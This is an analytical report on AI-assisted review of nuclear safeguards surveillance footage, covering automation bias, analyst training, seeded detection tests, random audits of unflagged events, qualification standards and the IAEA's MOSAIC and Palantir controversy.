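The radiologists who judged first seldom changed their minds, so much of their increase probably reflects real differences between the findings. The larger increase in the other group suggests that the triangle also influenced decisions, even with the score beside it. A manager who displays scores should therefore avoid a sharp change of colour or symbol at the alert threshold. Stein recommends showing how close a result is to a decision threshold as prominently as the result itself.

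Experiments give little evidence that adding a reason to a flag helps analysts judge it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people followed 69.9% of correct advice without written explanations and 74.6% with them. They overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations made correct advice more persuasive, but the study found no evidence that they helped people distinguish it from wrong advice.

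Explanations can also mislead. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people made a choice, saw the software's suggestion and could then switch. When the suggestion was wrong and came with a text explanation, people without experience of AI switched to it 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those with experience. When the explanation was a bar chart, those with experience switched 59.0% of the time. An explanation that suits one analyst may therefore not suit another.

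Stein describes a similar result from a randomised study of clinicians in 13 US states. Biased software reduced their diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points compared with no software. When the software also explained its output, accuracy was still 9.1 points lower, and the difference between the two versions was not statistically significant. This is good reason not to treat explanations as a safeguard, especially alongside the earlier finding that detailed explanations may have made wrong labels more harmful to document classifiers.

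One cause may be that many explanations are produced after the software has reached its result. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that these only approximate the software's calculations, and that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same output. Giving analysts evidence they can check is safer. For example, an analyst who reads "cask at 14:05, no transfer declared that day" can open both the picture and the record, whereas "Unusual pattern, 91% confidence" gives the analyst nothing to compare.

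The screen can also show events that the software did not flag. Opening the events immediately before and after each of the 11 flagged ones would add at most 22 events and 44 minutes, and would keep about 97% of the time saving. It might reveal that a flask passed through a second doorway, or that a flagged movement was part of a longer operation. It would not reveal a relevant event weeks away from any flag. To catch some of those, the software could add a few events that scored just below the alert threshold, though this would still leave out any that it scored very low.

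Finally, the screen can state what the software cannot detect. General warnings to watch for errors had little effect in the Sandia experiments, so the statement should give analysts something specific to do. For example, it could read, "This detector has no training on containers smaller than a cask, and the lights failed from 02:00 to 03:10." An analyst would then know to look for smaller containers and, if the camera takes a picture every five minutes, which 14 pictures to open. An agency should test the wording on its own analysts, because *The message matters* reports that changes to the software's recommendations affected how well people detected rare cancers.

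### Training, feedback and fatigue

Training works better when people experience the software's mistakes. According to Stein, training with deliberate automation failures reduced pilots' automation bias more than warnings that failures were possible, but it did not eliminate the bias.

General education about AI may not be enough either. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of AI training, received advice from a language model. Those given advice with deliberate errors reasoned less accurately than those given unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the harm.

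A safeguards agency could train its analysts on errors the detector has made at the facilities where they work. An analyst might review footage that includes ten stretches where the software missed a cask, without knowing which ones, and then see the answers. If the detector fails mainly when a crane hides part of the cask, the analyst learns to search those scenes more carefully. The agency would have to collect these errors from footage that people had reviewed in full, and update the set whenever the software changed.

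Analysts also need feedback after training, because they seldom learn from routine work what they have missed. Seeded tests can provide it if managers share the results soon after each test, along with the footage, and not only as an annual score. Without this feedback, analysts who know of no misses over a long period could assume they have missed nothing.

Tiredness and boredom make careful searching harder. For *Hey Inspecta!*, Smartt, Gastelum and colleagues (2021) interviewed eight former inspectors and other experts about inspection work. More than one named surveillance review among the tedious, difficult or error-prone tasks, and interviewees said that tired eyes and repetition contributed to mistakes. The interviews support short sessions and rotation between tasks, but they don't show how long a session should be. Rotating analysts between facilities too often could do harm, because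 knowing what normally happens in a particular reactor hall helps them recognise what is unusual.

Time pressure can undo any of these arrangements. If a manager expects analysts to clear 700 events in the time needed for 11, they will stop searching the other events, whatever the written procedure requires. Stein argues that even reviewers with months to finish may come to accept the software's results out of habit, particularly when the documents are long and tedious to check.

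### Losing the skill of searching

Analysts who open only flagged events get little practice at finding anything themselves. The best direct evidence that this matters comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, by Budzyń and colleagues, covers 1,443 procedures that 19 experienced doctors in Poland carried out without AI. The doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before their clinics introduced detection software, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

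The decline is large enough to worry any agency that plans to return to manual review if its software fails. But the study compared only two periods, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the decline. It also does not show whether the doctors would have recovered their skill with practice.

Seeing mainly flagged events may also change what analysts expect. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, half of the 758 mammograms came from women with cancer, far more than in ordinary screening. The study radiologists, working without AI, flagged 59% of these mammograms, while the original screening radiologists had flagged 34%. The study radiologists found more of the cancers but also raised many more false alarms. Some of the difference may come from the artificial setting, where a mistake harmed no one. Still, an analyst used to a list full of relevant events could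 judge ordinary footage differently from one who sees the whole stream.

Stein recommends that staff do selected reviews without AI on a regular schedule. In the example of 700 events in six months, one month of unassisted review would cover about 117 events. Reviewing these and the flagged events from the other five months would take 4.2 hours and keep about 83% of the time saved. The agency would also have to maintain its older review tools and written procedures.

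### Spending the time where a miss matters most

Every safeguard uses up time that the software saved. If analysts judge all 700 events first, they save no time, and a second independent review doubles the original workload. An agency that adopted every precaution in full would spend longer on review than it did without the software.

The German screening results strengthen this objection. Among 154,891 mammograms that the software tagged as normal, further investigation led to only 20 cancer diagnoses. At an average of 39 seconds each, reading them all would take one radiologist nearly 1,700 hours. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read these mammograms, the software group's detection rate would still have been 16.7% above that of ordinary screening, compared with 17.6% in the actual study. But the software dismissed only 59% of the mammograms in this group, a much smaller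 share than a safeguards detector that dismisses 98% of events.

An agency can answer the objection by requiring an independent first judgement only for conclusions that significantly affect safety. Stein proposes this limit because checking everything this way would cost too much. Experts may already judge serious cases somewhat more independently. In the study by Fogliato and colleagues, seeing the software's output first raised agreement with its flags from 65% to 76% for less serious conditions, but only from 65% to 67% for critical ones. This comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers made it after seeing the main results.

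The best evidence that uneven effort can work is the Swedish MASAI trial, in which a second radiologist read only the mammograms that the software scored 10 out of 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that this arrangement detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without AI. Both approaches correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women.

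About 90% of the mammograms went to a single reader, according to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Every 100 mammograms thus needed about 110 readings instead of 200, a 45% reduction, which is close to the 44% the trial measured. The saving came from dropping most second readings, so an agency that now reviews its footage once would save nothing by copying this design. Its 700 events would need 770 readings, which would take 25.7 hours instead of 23.3.

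To save time, such an agency has to leave some events unread and choose carefully which ones to search. An analyst could review 70 of the 700 events without seeing any flags, then open all the flagged ones. This would take at most 2.7 hours and keep about 90% of the saving. If a second analyst independently reviewed the same 70 and a third person resolved disagreements on a tenth of them, the total would rise to 5.3 hours and keep 79% of the saving. Reviewing the 70 events would also give analysts regular practice at searching.

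The agency should not choose those events by the software's score, which is how MASAI chose cases for second readings. Extra review of high-scoring events can help analysts recognise what the software found, but it cannot reveal a relevant event that the software scored low. Better reasons for choosing an event include an opened seal, a failed lamp, an unexplained measurement or a camera that watches plutonium. Suppose the software missed two relevant events. A random sample of 70 would contain 0.2 of them on average. If one of the two happened while a seal was open, and the agency reviewed all the footage from that period, analysts would review at least that one.

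A state that learned these rules could move material at other times, so some of the 70 should still be chosen at random. The manager also has to reserve the hours before reassigning staff. Otherwise the review of unflagged events will probably be the first task that analysts drop in a busy month.

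## Qualifying the system and auditing what it discards

Testing the detector on labelled footage and the analysts on training cases is not enough to show how well the review works, because the detector's flags can change how carefully analysts search. For this reason, Gastelum, Divis and colleagues (2021), in *User Performance Differences in Domain-General and Domain-Specific Interactions with ML*, recommend testing the whole system as well as the algorithm. This means placing known relevant events in the raw data and counting them as found only if an analyst recognises them.

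Nuclear power plants have long experience of such tests, because they have to qualify the methods they use to look for cracks in reactor components. In these inspections too, software picks out a few signals from a mass of uneventful data for analysts to judge. The main difference is that people may be trying to hide what nuclear monitoring is meant to detect.

### AI screening of reactor heads

The steel lid of a pressurised water reactor has 60 to 80 small openings, called penetrations, which inspectors scan with ultrasound during shutdowns. EPRI Journal's *From Hours to Minutes* (2025) describes software that the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American research organisation, developed to screen the results. Without it, analysts search the equivalent of four miles (6.4 km) of data for each lid, and a flaw may take up a quarter of an inch of that data. A full review takes 90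 to 120 hours, at about 90 minutes per penetration.

In field trials, the software flagged about 3% of the data on average, equivalent to roughly 190 metres. EPRI (2025) reports that review time fell from four days to about four hours in one trial. EPRI freezes each model once it is qualified, so the same data always give the same output. If the model kept changing in use, the plant would be running a version that had not passed the test.

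The Ringhals plant in Sweden used the software at two reactors in 2025, and the AI screened all the data before any analyst saw them. To qualify, the software first had to find every flaw in a blind test on metal mock-ups. Analysts then received the flagged areas and access to the rest of the data, and everyone who took the test passed.

This procedure tested the software and then the analysts. Because the software missed nothing, the procedure could not show whether analysts would catch an event the software missed. A safeguards agency could test this by removing the flags from a few seeded events, so that analysts could find them only through their own search.

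At first the Ringhals analysts distrusted the software and reviewed all the data themselves. Within several days they were confident that it was missing nothing, and at the second shutdown the plant relied on it from the start. Real flaws are so rare that a few days of agreement prove little, and the blind test was a much better reason to rely on the software. If those few days of data had contained three flaws and the software had found all three, its true detection rate could still have been as low as 37% (at 95% confidence).

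### Two analysts and a resolution step

Steam generators, which use heat from the reactor's water to make steam, contain thousands of thin metal tubes. Inspectors pass a coil through each tube to induce electric currents in the metal, and cracks disturb these currents. A primary and a secondary analyst read the data independently, and a resolution analyst settles their differences.

Argonne National Laboratory tested this arrangement with 11 teams on a mock-up of 400 tubes containing hundreds of flaws, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the results in *Eddy Current Reliability Results from the Steam Generator Mock-up Analysis Round-Robin*. Among the stronger signals that teams checked with a second type of probe, they correctly identified an average of 98% of the deepest cracks on the outside of the tubes. However, every team missed one crack that went an estimated 39% of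 the way through the tube wall.

The extra check can also remove correct findings. Data from the second probe sometimes led analysts to dismiss real cracks in dented parts of the tubes. An agency that uses a resolution step should therefore keep each analyst's original judgement, so it can tell whether a missed event was overlooked in the search or discarded afterwards.

Software for analysing these data dates from the early 1980s, and plants have used it in place of the primary analyst, the secondary analyst or both. NRC's *Application of Automated Analysis Software to Eddy Current Inspection Data* sets out the industry's conditions for replacing both. The two programs must use different kinds of algorithm, and buying them from different suppliers does not guarantee this. At least one team of people should also review how the programs have classified the signals, though that review may not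 reveal a flaw that both programs failed to report.

Argonne also ran a widely used commercial program on data from the mock-up. The program detected at least as many flaws as human analysts, provided the researchers accepted more false calls. But the researchers warned that such programs can miss signals a person would see, especially from a new form of damage absent from the data used to set them up. They concluded that some manual analysis would help catch unusual signals.

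### Rules for qualification

European rules depend on what the software does. *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021), from the European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ), distinguishes four uses. ENIQ (2026) has since added it to the recommended practices listed in its general methodology.

| Use of the software | What qualification has to address |
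|---|---|
| It screens the data separately from a full human analysis | Whether its results influence the analyst |
| It alerts an analyst who still reviews everything | The effect of its alerts on the analyst |
| It selects the parts that the analyst reviews | Detection and location of flaws, because the software takes responsibility for the rest |
| It works alone | Every part of the analysis |

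An inspector who opens only 11 flagged events out of 700 lets the software choose what to review, so the software's ability to detect relevant events needs the closest testing.

ENIQ concludes that all four uses require qualification, but EPRI says that backup use requires only training for the analysts, not qualification of the software. EPRI's position is reasonable only if analysts finish and record their own judgement before they see the output. Even then, they may search less carefully if they know that software will check their work, so safeguards agencies would do better to follow ENIQ.

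ENIQ also recommends a blind trial on data not used to develop the software. The agency should divide camera footage by event or by period. If it divides individual pictures at random, nearly identical pictures of the same cask movement will end up in both the training set and the test set, and the score will be too high. The trial should include types of flaw that were scarce in the training data, since these may be the hardest for the software to detect even if they are easy for a person.

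A test of detection alone is easy to pass, because an inspector who calls everything a flaw detects 100% of flaws. For this reason, *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021), written for NASA, also requires a test of false calls, with a suggested limit of 1%.

Elen, Prowant and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis*, tested a commercial program that was far from meeting such a limit. On welded pipe mock-ups, it found 37 of 40 flaws (92.5%), with a false-call probability of 44%. The 95% bounds on its detection rate were 81% and 99%, so the test did not establish that it finds at least 90% of flaws. Elen reports in *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections* that a later version found every flaw but made more false calls.

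The same project showed that a detector can fail badly on new material. Researchers trained a neural network on a steel plate with saw cuts and applied it to a pipe with fatigue cracks. It missed the flaw in all 128 images that contained one. Because it raised no false alarms on the other 352 images, its accuracy was still 73%. On a different pipe, a network trained on the same plate flagged 262 of the 270 images with flaws and raised no false alarms. A good result at one facility is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work at another.

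### How many seeded events to use

If a system detects a share R of relevant events, its chance of finding all of n independent seeded events is Rⁿ. A perfect score is convincing when a system with a detection rate of only R would be unlikely to achieve it. To show a detection rate of at least R with confidence C, the number of seeded events must satisfy:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R)

Quality Digest gives this formula for industrial testing. For 90% detection with 95% confidence, n is ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.90) = 28.4, which rounds up to 29. A system that detects 90% of anomalies would get a perfect score on 29 tests 4.7% of the time (0.90²⁹), just under the 5% allowed. The last column below shows how often a good system, with a true detection rate of 98%, would get a perfect score.

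| Detection rate to show | Confidence | Seeded events, all found | Chance that a 98% system finds them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 11 | 80% |
| 90% | 95% | 29 | 56% |
| 95% | 95% | 59 | 30% |

According to the NRC, the American standard for automated analysis of steam-generator data is 80% detection with 90% confidence for every category of flaw. *Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning* (2019) explains that the usual standard for other inspections is 90% detection with 95% confidence. A system can meet this second standard by detecting all 29 events in a 29-event test. But a system that detects 98% of events would fail that test nearly half the time, so one miss doesn't prove that a system is bad.

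The aerospace industry allows for this with a second attempt. ASTM's *Quantifying Probability of Detection (POD) Using the Binomial Distribution* explains that an inspector who misses one of 29 flaws may try 17 more, and that 45 out of 46 supports the same claim as 29 out of 29. But the second attempt raises the chance that an inspector who detects exactly 90% of flaws will pass from 4.7% to 7.2%. An agency that wants the full 95% confidence should decide in advance to use 46 seeded events and allow one miss.

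The seeded events must be independent and of the same type and difficulty, so six pictures of one cask movement count as one event. To make the 90% claim separately for four kinds of container in three kinds of lighting, an agency needs 12 sets of 29 seeded events, or 348 in total.

Every seeded event should pass through both the software and the analyst. If the software flags all 29 but the analyst dismisses two, the system has found 27, a result that supports a claim of only about 80% detection.

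Declared movements can supply part of the test with little extra work, because the operator's records show when they happened. A camera with 11 declared movements every six months would provide 29 in about 16 months. These movements test how well the system finds ordinary, declared transfers, which is the easiest part of its job.

### The limits of seeded tests

Artificial events can be easier to detect than real ones. In the steam-generator exercise, analysts found machined notches and laser-cut slots more often than real corrosion cracks of similar depth. The NRC warns that detection rates based on notches are unrealistically high for deep cracks. The safeguards equivalent would be a clean, well-lit picture of a cask pasted into footage of an empty room. If developers trained the detector on similar composite pictures, it might recognise traces of the editing rather than the cask.

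Argonne dealt with this by having a group of experts compare the signals from its laboratory-made cracks with those from real ones. Before using seeded footage, an agency could ask experienced inspectors to compare it with real footage. It could also stage real movements with an empty cask. These look right, but they need the operator's cooperation, which reveals the test to the facility.

Footage with inserted pictures would fail the check of the camera's authentication code, so the agency has to verify the original first and add seeded events only to a working copy. Someone outside the review team must keep a list of the seeded events and remove them from the findings before anyone acts on those findings. Otherwise, the agency might ask a state to explain a movement that the agency's own staff had invented.

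Analysts may also learn to recognise the tests, for example if seeded events always arrive at the start of a month or show the same cask from the same angle. The agency can check by asking analysts afterwards which events they thought were tests. Seeding also makes relevant events more common, and people find targets more easily when they are more common. Adding 29 seeded events to a camera that normally shows 11 relevant ones in six months would raise the share of relevant events from 1.6% to 5.5%. Spreading the tests over several years or many cameras keeps that share closer to normal, but the agency then waits longer for a result or learns only about the average camera.

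The most serious limit of seeded tests is that staff can include only events they have thought of. A detector might find all 59 seeded casks and never flag a man carrying a sample bottle. A seeded test therefore measures the detection rate only for the kinds of event tested, under the conditions of the test. Hansen reports that the American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators have acknowledged a similar problem with AI in power plants, finding that no method yet exists to quantify the probability that an AI component will fail.

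### Auditing the discarded events

In a random audit, analysts review a random sample of the events that the software did not flag. Any relevant event they find is a software miss, whatever caused it, so the audit can reveal kinds of misses that no one anticipated.

The IAEA already uses the mathematics of random sampling to decide how many items of nuclear material to measure. Geist (2017), in *IAEA Sampling Plan*, a training course from Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives the formula:

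n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of items, D is the smallest number a state would have to falsify to obtain a significant quantity, and β is the accepted chance that the sample contains none of them. In the course's example, a power plant has 100 fuel assemblies, each containing 5.2 kg of uranium-235. The significant quantity for low enriched uranium is 75 kg of uranium-235, so a state would have to take 15 assemblies. For a 50% chance of detection, n is 100 × (1 − 0.5^(1/15)) = 4.5, so inspectors measure five.

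Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, explain that the IAEA's formula approximates an exact one. The exact chance that a random sample of n events contains none of the D relevant ones is:

P = [(N − n) ÷ N] × [(N − n − 1) ÷ (N − 1)] × … (D factors in all)

In the Joint Research Centre's example, the software flagged 11 events and discarded 689. If analysts checked 100 of the discarded events at random and found none relevant, they could rule out 19 or more relevant events among the 689 at 95% confidence, but there could still be as many as 18. The chance of finding none in the sample would be 4.9% if 19 of the discarded events were relevant and 5.7% if 18 were. With 18 misses, recall would be 38% (11 of 29), even if all 11 flagged events were relevant.

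The next table shows how many of the 689 events analysts must check, at two minutes each, for a 95% chance of opening at least one relevant event.

| Relevant events among the 689 | Events to check | Share of the 689 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 100 | 15% | 3.3 |
| 10 | 178 | 26% | 5.9 |
| 5 | 310 | 45% | 10.3 |
| 2 | 535 | 78% | 17.8 |
| 1 | 655 | 95% | 21.8 |

For a single event, the formula reduces to n = N × (1 − β), or 689 × 0.95 = 654.6. Ruling out even one miss therefore takes almost as long as reviewing everything, so the software saves hardly any time.

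These figures assume that analysts recognise every relevant event they open. If they recognise only 65%, an audit of 100 events that finds nothing relevant means that up to about 30 relevant events could remain, instead of 18. At that rate, if only one relevant event had been missed, no sample could give a 95% chance of finding it, because analysts would overlook it 35% of the time even if they opened all 689 events. Mixing the sample with the flagged events and hiding the flags helps, because analysts then do not open the sample expecting to find nothing.

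Audits are much better at finding systematic failures than isolated misses. If someone had moved the camera and caused the software to miss 50 relevant events, a sample of 100 would include at least one of them more than 99.9% of the time. If the software had missed only one event, the sample would include it just 14.5% of the time. A random audit can therefore reveal that a detector has stopped working or cannot recognise a common kind of movement, but it cannot rule out a single missed rare event.

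Combining audits gives a stronger result for the average camera. If 30 cameras each had the same numbers and all 30 audits found nothing, at most 19 relevant events could remain among the 20,670 discarded. With 330 relevant events flagged, overall recall would be at least about 95%, but most of the 19 missed events could still be from one camera.

### Changes after approval

A frozen model can become less reliable when the place it monitors changes. If a contractor turns the camera slightly, replaces the lamps or brings in a new kind of container, the detector may be working under conditions its qualification didn't cover. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that regulators and plant operators proposed limiting AI that monitors power plants to conditions like those of its training. To apply this precaution to a camera, the software could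 compare the positions of fixed features, such as the pond's edge, with those in an approved picture and send all the footage to an analyst if the positions no longer match.

ENIQ suggests watching the number of false alarms for early signs of trouble. Irrelevant events are so much more common than relevant ones that a failing detector will probably raise extra false alarms before anyone notices a miss. This check is useful and takes little effort, but the network that missed all 128 flaw images raised no false alarms. An agency should therefore investigate an unusual fall as well as a rise. If a camera normally produces four false alarms a month at random times, chance alone would produce ten or more in less than 1% of months and none in about 2%.

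Updating the software creates a new system, even if the screen looks the same. ASTM's (2021) guide to software-assisted defect detection covers only systems whose code and settings stay fixed after qualification. For steam generators, an independent qualified analyst has to review and approve any change to the software's settings. ENIQ describes a method in which the qualified model stays frozen while a second one learns from new data, and inspectors do not use the second model's results until it has also qualified.

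This will be hard to apply where inspectors train a separate classifier for each camera. With 400 classifiers, showing 90% detection for each would take 11,600 seeded events, and retraining them all would mean repeating all the tests. It would be more practical to keep a fixed set of fully reviewed footage for every camera, test each new version of its classifier on that footage before release, and reserve the full seeded test for cameras that watch the most sensitive material.

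Retraining on analysts' past decisions can also reinforce the software's blind spots, as could happen with NET-VISA. Suppose 100 relevant movements take place in a year and the software fails to flag the ten that involve an unfamiliar container. Analysts who open only flagged events will record the other 90. The software flagged all 90, so its recall appears to be 100%. If developers then label everything else irrelevant, they train the new version to treat the ten missed movements as normal. If it misses 15 the following year, its recall will still appear to be 100%.

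Random audits help break this cycle because they add labels for events that the software did not choose. Developers should leave unreviewed events out of the training data or mark them as unknown. They should also keep some fully reviewed footage out of all training, because the agency needs it to compare one version of the software with the next.

### A state that learns what is not flagged

Ordinary drift is accidental, but a state can deliberately look for the detector's weaknesses. The state's operators know where the cameras are and which movements prompt questions from the agency. They could leave a few harmless movements out of their declarations, as if by clerical error, and see which ones the agency asks about. Repeated small errors deserve attention even when each has an innocent explanation.

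An agency can make such learning harder by keeping the alert threshold, the software version and the rules for choosing audits confidential. Secrecy alone is a weak defence, because a state can watch the agency's behaviour for years. The agency can also give a small team full access to the detector and ask them to stage movements that it does not flag. Those movements become seeded tests for the next version.

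Random audits are especially useful here because a state cannot avoid them by learning what the software overlooks. If analysts check 100 of the 689 discarded events, the sample has a 14.5% chance of including a single hidden movement and a 79% chance of including at least one of ten. This could deter a state that needs many small removals. It is less useful against a single large removal, and a large cask of spent fuel can contain more than a significant quantity of plutonium. Geist gives the IAEA's detection target for verifying plutonium as 90%. To reach that for a single movement, analysts would have to check 621 of the 689 events, even if they never overlooked anything.

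Neither audits nor seeded tests protect against replayed footage, so the agency still needs authentication codes, seals and measurements of the material.

### What to record

The following figures are useful only if the agency keeps them separately for each camera and software version.

| Measure | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Share of seeded events that the software flags | Software misses of a known kind |
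| Share of flagged seeded events that analysts recognise | Analysts dismissing correct flags |
| Share of seeded events found after staff remove the flag | Analysts no longer searching for themselves |
| Relevant events found in random audits, and the number checked | Blind spots that nobody thought to test |
| Declared movements with no matching flag | Loss of recall on ordinary transfers |
| False alarms per month, including unusually low counts | A changed scene or a detector that has stopped working |
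| Missing, dark or unauthenticated pictures | Gaps that no score can show |
| Date, reason and test results for every change to the software, camera or lighting | Use of a system that nobody has qualified |

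## Who answers for the conclusion

A state accused of hiding nuclear material will want to know who made the judgement and what evidence supports it. The IAEA answers that people draw its conclusions. This is formally true, but how much it means depends on what those people saw and whether they were free to disagree with the software.

### The IAEA's rule

In the report on its January 2025 workshop, the IAEA writes that AI "cannot replace IAEA analysts and inspectors nor recommend safeguards conclusions". The report summarises discussions with 30 outside experts and is not a regulation. Under its disclaimer, the participants are responsible for the views expressed, though the agency said it would use those views in writing its internal policies on AI.

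"Cannot" could mean that AI is unable to do these things or that the agency does not allow it to. The report also says that AI does not reason or distinguish correlation from causation, which are claims about ability. These claims are from January 2025 and are now dated. The leading systems of late 2026 can work through long technical problems step by step, and workshop participants themselves expected AI to progress from a tool to an expert and then to an autonomous agent.

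Accountability is a more lasting reason for the rule than AI's limitations, which better models would reduce. The Board can question the Director General, who can question the analysts, but nobody can hold a program responsible for a false accusation.

The rule's effect also depends on what counts as recommending a conclusion. The table compares a narrow reading, which covers only the final conclusion about a state, with a broad one, which covers the work leading up to it.

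| What the software does | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Discards 689 of 700 events | Allowed | Allowed only if people check a sample of them |
| Labels a movement "declared transfer" | Allowed | Allowed only if the analyst compares the footage with the records |
| Drafts a statement that all of a state's material is accounted for | Not allowed | Not allowed |

The workshop report supports the broad reading because it also calls for human control of safeguards processes and the resulting findings. Participants advised the agency to document its use of AI and check the output's quality throughout each system's life.

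In January 2026 the IAEA announced SGAi, an initiative that aims to make safeguards more efficient with AI, with policies, procedures and governance to ensure responsible use. Those policies could settle which reading applies.

### MOSAIC and Palantir

The best-known dispute about software and IAEA conclusions concerns MOSAIC (Modernization of Safeguards Information Technology). The IAEA (2018) describes it as a three-year project that cost €41 million, employed 150 in-house professionals and produced more than 20 applications. Staff use these to plan inspections, write reports, process states' declarations and search records that used to be on paper. MOSAIC also raised the number of open-source items the agency collects from tens of thousands a year to 140 million.

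*The Modernization of Safeguards Information Technology (MOSAIC)*, by IAEA officials Abazi and Coyne (2018), describes custom-built applications that replaced a 20-year-old mainframe. Much of MOSAIC is ordinary record-keeping, so it is misleading to call the whole system an AI platform. But parts of it bear more directly on the agency's judgements. The IAEA's earlier article *IT Upgrades Strengthen Nuclear Safeguards Worldwide* mentions analytics and visualisation tools that "support the drawing of safeguards conclusions".

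The IAEA's 2018 announcement does not mention Palantir, an American data-analysis company that also works for armed forces and intelligence agencies. Bloomberg's *Peter Thiel in Eye of Iran Storm as Deadline Looms for Trump* (May 2018) reported that Palantir had spent years adapting its predictive-policing software for IAEA inspectors. Citing IAEA documents, Bloomberg described the software as the "analytical core" of MOSAIC. The software turned databases into maps of the links between people, places and nuclear material.

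According to Bloomberg, the software could process about 400 million digital objects from around the world, including social media posts and satellite pictures from inside Iran. It also helped the agency plan and justify unscheduled inspections, including the 60 held in Iran since the 2015 nuclear deal took effect in 2016. An IAEA spokesman said that the agency's data-mining programme operated in a secure environment and within its existing legal framework, but his quoted remarks neither confirmed nor denied Palantir's role.

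The evidence on MOSAIC fits a system built mostly by the IAEA's own staff, with Palantir software used for some of the analysis. Later accounts often treat the system as a Palantir product. PassBlue's *Palantir, Seemingly Everywhere All at Once* (2025), for example, states that the IAEA contracted the company in 2015 to modernise its systems in a $50 million project. €41 million was worth roughly $50 million in 2018, so both figures probably describe the whole project and not what the agency paid Palantir.

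### The claim that an algorithm accused Iran

On 31 May 2025 the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, issued the report on Iran's undeclared nuclear material. The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June, and Israel attacked Iran the next day. A week later, *The Key Nuclear Allegation That Started the Iran-Israeli War* (Crooke, 2025) alleged that a Palantir algorithm had shaped the report by inferring hostile intent from indirect signs.

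Crooke, a former British intelligence officer, offers no document showing this. The article quotes a passage that dates the Board's decision to 6 June instead of 12 June. The article also turns the 60 unscheduled inspections that Bloomberg reported into more than 60 suspected sites. The journalist Klarenberg also gave MOSAIC a central role in July 2025, but wrote that the IAEA report presented no new evidence. If that is right, the algorithm had apparently not discovered anything.

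Byline Times' *Palantir’s Double Conflict of Interest in the War Against Iran* (2026) makes the more specific claim that MOSAIC flagged an apparent surge of enriched uranium between 6 and 12 June 2025. The article cites no document for this either. Such a flag could not have influenced a report that the agency had finished on 31 May. It also does not match the reasons in the IAEA Board's resolution, which refers to Iran's failure to cooperate since 2019.

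The official record points to other evidence. The IAEA prepared the May report because the Board asked in November 2024 for a full assessment of outstanding issues. The IAEA names the three locations as Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. UN News (2025) reported that on 9 June Grossi drew attention to man-made uranium particles, which are physical evidence.

Iran's formal reply, in the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), suggests that saboteurs left the particles and does not deny that they exist. It also notes that the agency examined Lavisan-Shian and closed the matter in 2004, 11 years before MOSAIC began. The agency therefore did not need MOSAIC to identify that site.

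The published evidence does not support the claim that an algorithm produced the findings, but software could still have had a smaller influence on what analysts read. The report drew on all the relevant information available to the agency, which presumably included material that staff had collected or searched with MOSAIC. A program could have brought a document or a connection to an analyst's attention.

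### Grossi's replies

IAEA Director General Grossi answered the criticism at a press conference in New York on 29 October 2025. UNifeed's *UN / IAEA Grossi Presser* (2025) reports that he "vigorously" rejected an Iranian journalist's suggestion that an IAEA report led to a war, and said the report contained nothing fundamentally different from earlier ones. Citizen Portal's *Grossi* (2025), a machine-written summary of the event, quotes him as denying that the agency blindly follows "some mysterious AI platform". It also reports him as saying that AI helps filter and order sources such as scientific publications, while inspectors draw the conclusions.

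Grossi repeated the point to FRANCE 24 in November. Iran International's *IAEA chief says Iran still capable of building nuclear weapons* (2025) quotes him as saying "our findings are made by human inspectors, not machines". *We must return to diplomacy* (Le Masurier, Falk and Schaeffner, 2025) has "conclusions" instead of "findings". The difference matters a little, because people could draw every conclusion about a state even if software influenced many of the underlying findings.

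Le Masurier and colleagues also report that Grossi denied speculation about the agency's use of predictive programs like "Palantir's Mosaic". Taken literally, his denial conflicts with Bloomberg's account, unless the agency has since stopped using the software. Grossi may only have meant that such programs do not judge compliance, which is consistent with both accounts. The reported answers do not show whether the agency still uses Palantir's software or how much its ranking determines what analysts read.

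### When software selects the evidence

Grossi's argument is strongest when the agency accuses a state. In Iran's case, the agency had uranium particles to examine, Iran had years to explain them, and the Board voted. The particles would still have been evidence even if software had first drawn attention to the site where they were found.

The argument is much weaker when the agency reports that a state has diverted nothing, because that conclusion depends partly on an absence of evidence. Suppose an analyst opens only the 11 flagged events out of 700, matches them all to declared transfers and reports no discrepancy. The analyst wrote the report, but its conclusion about the other 689 events comes from the software.

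In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered a similar question in a case about SCHUFA, a German company whose credit scores lenders used when deciding whether to grant loans. The court held that producing a score could itself be an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. The case concerned personal data rights, so it does not bind a nuclear inspectorate, but it shows why a person's formal approval may not be enough.

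An analyst has more control if they can check the original data, which requires time as well as permission. Looking at the 689 unflagged events would take about 23 hours at two minutes each, so an analyst with half a day for the whole review could not look at them all, even with permission.

The analyst must also be able to reject a flag without penalty. An agency can require the same short explanation whether the analyst accepts or rejects a flag, so that accepting is not the easier choice. It should judge a rejection by the evidence available at the time, because an analyst who fears blame for every mistake will escalate every flag.

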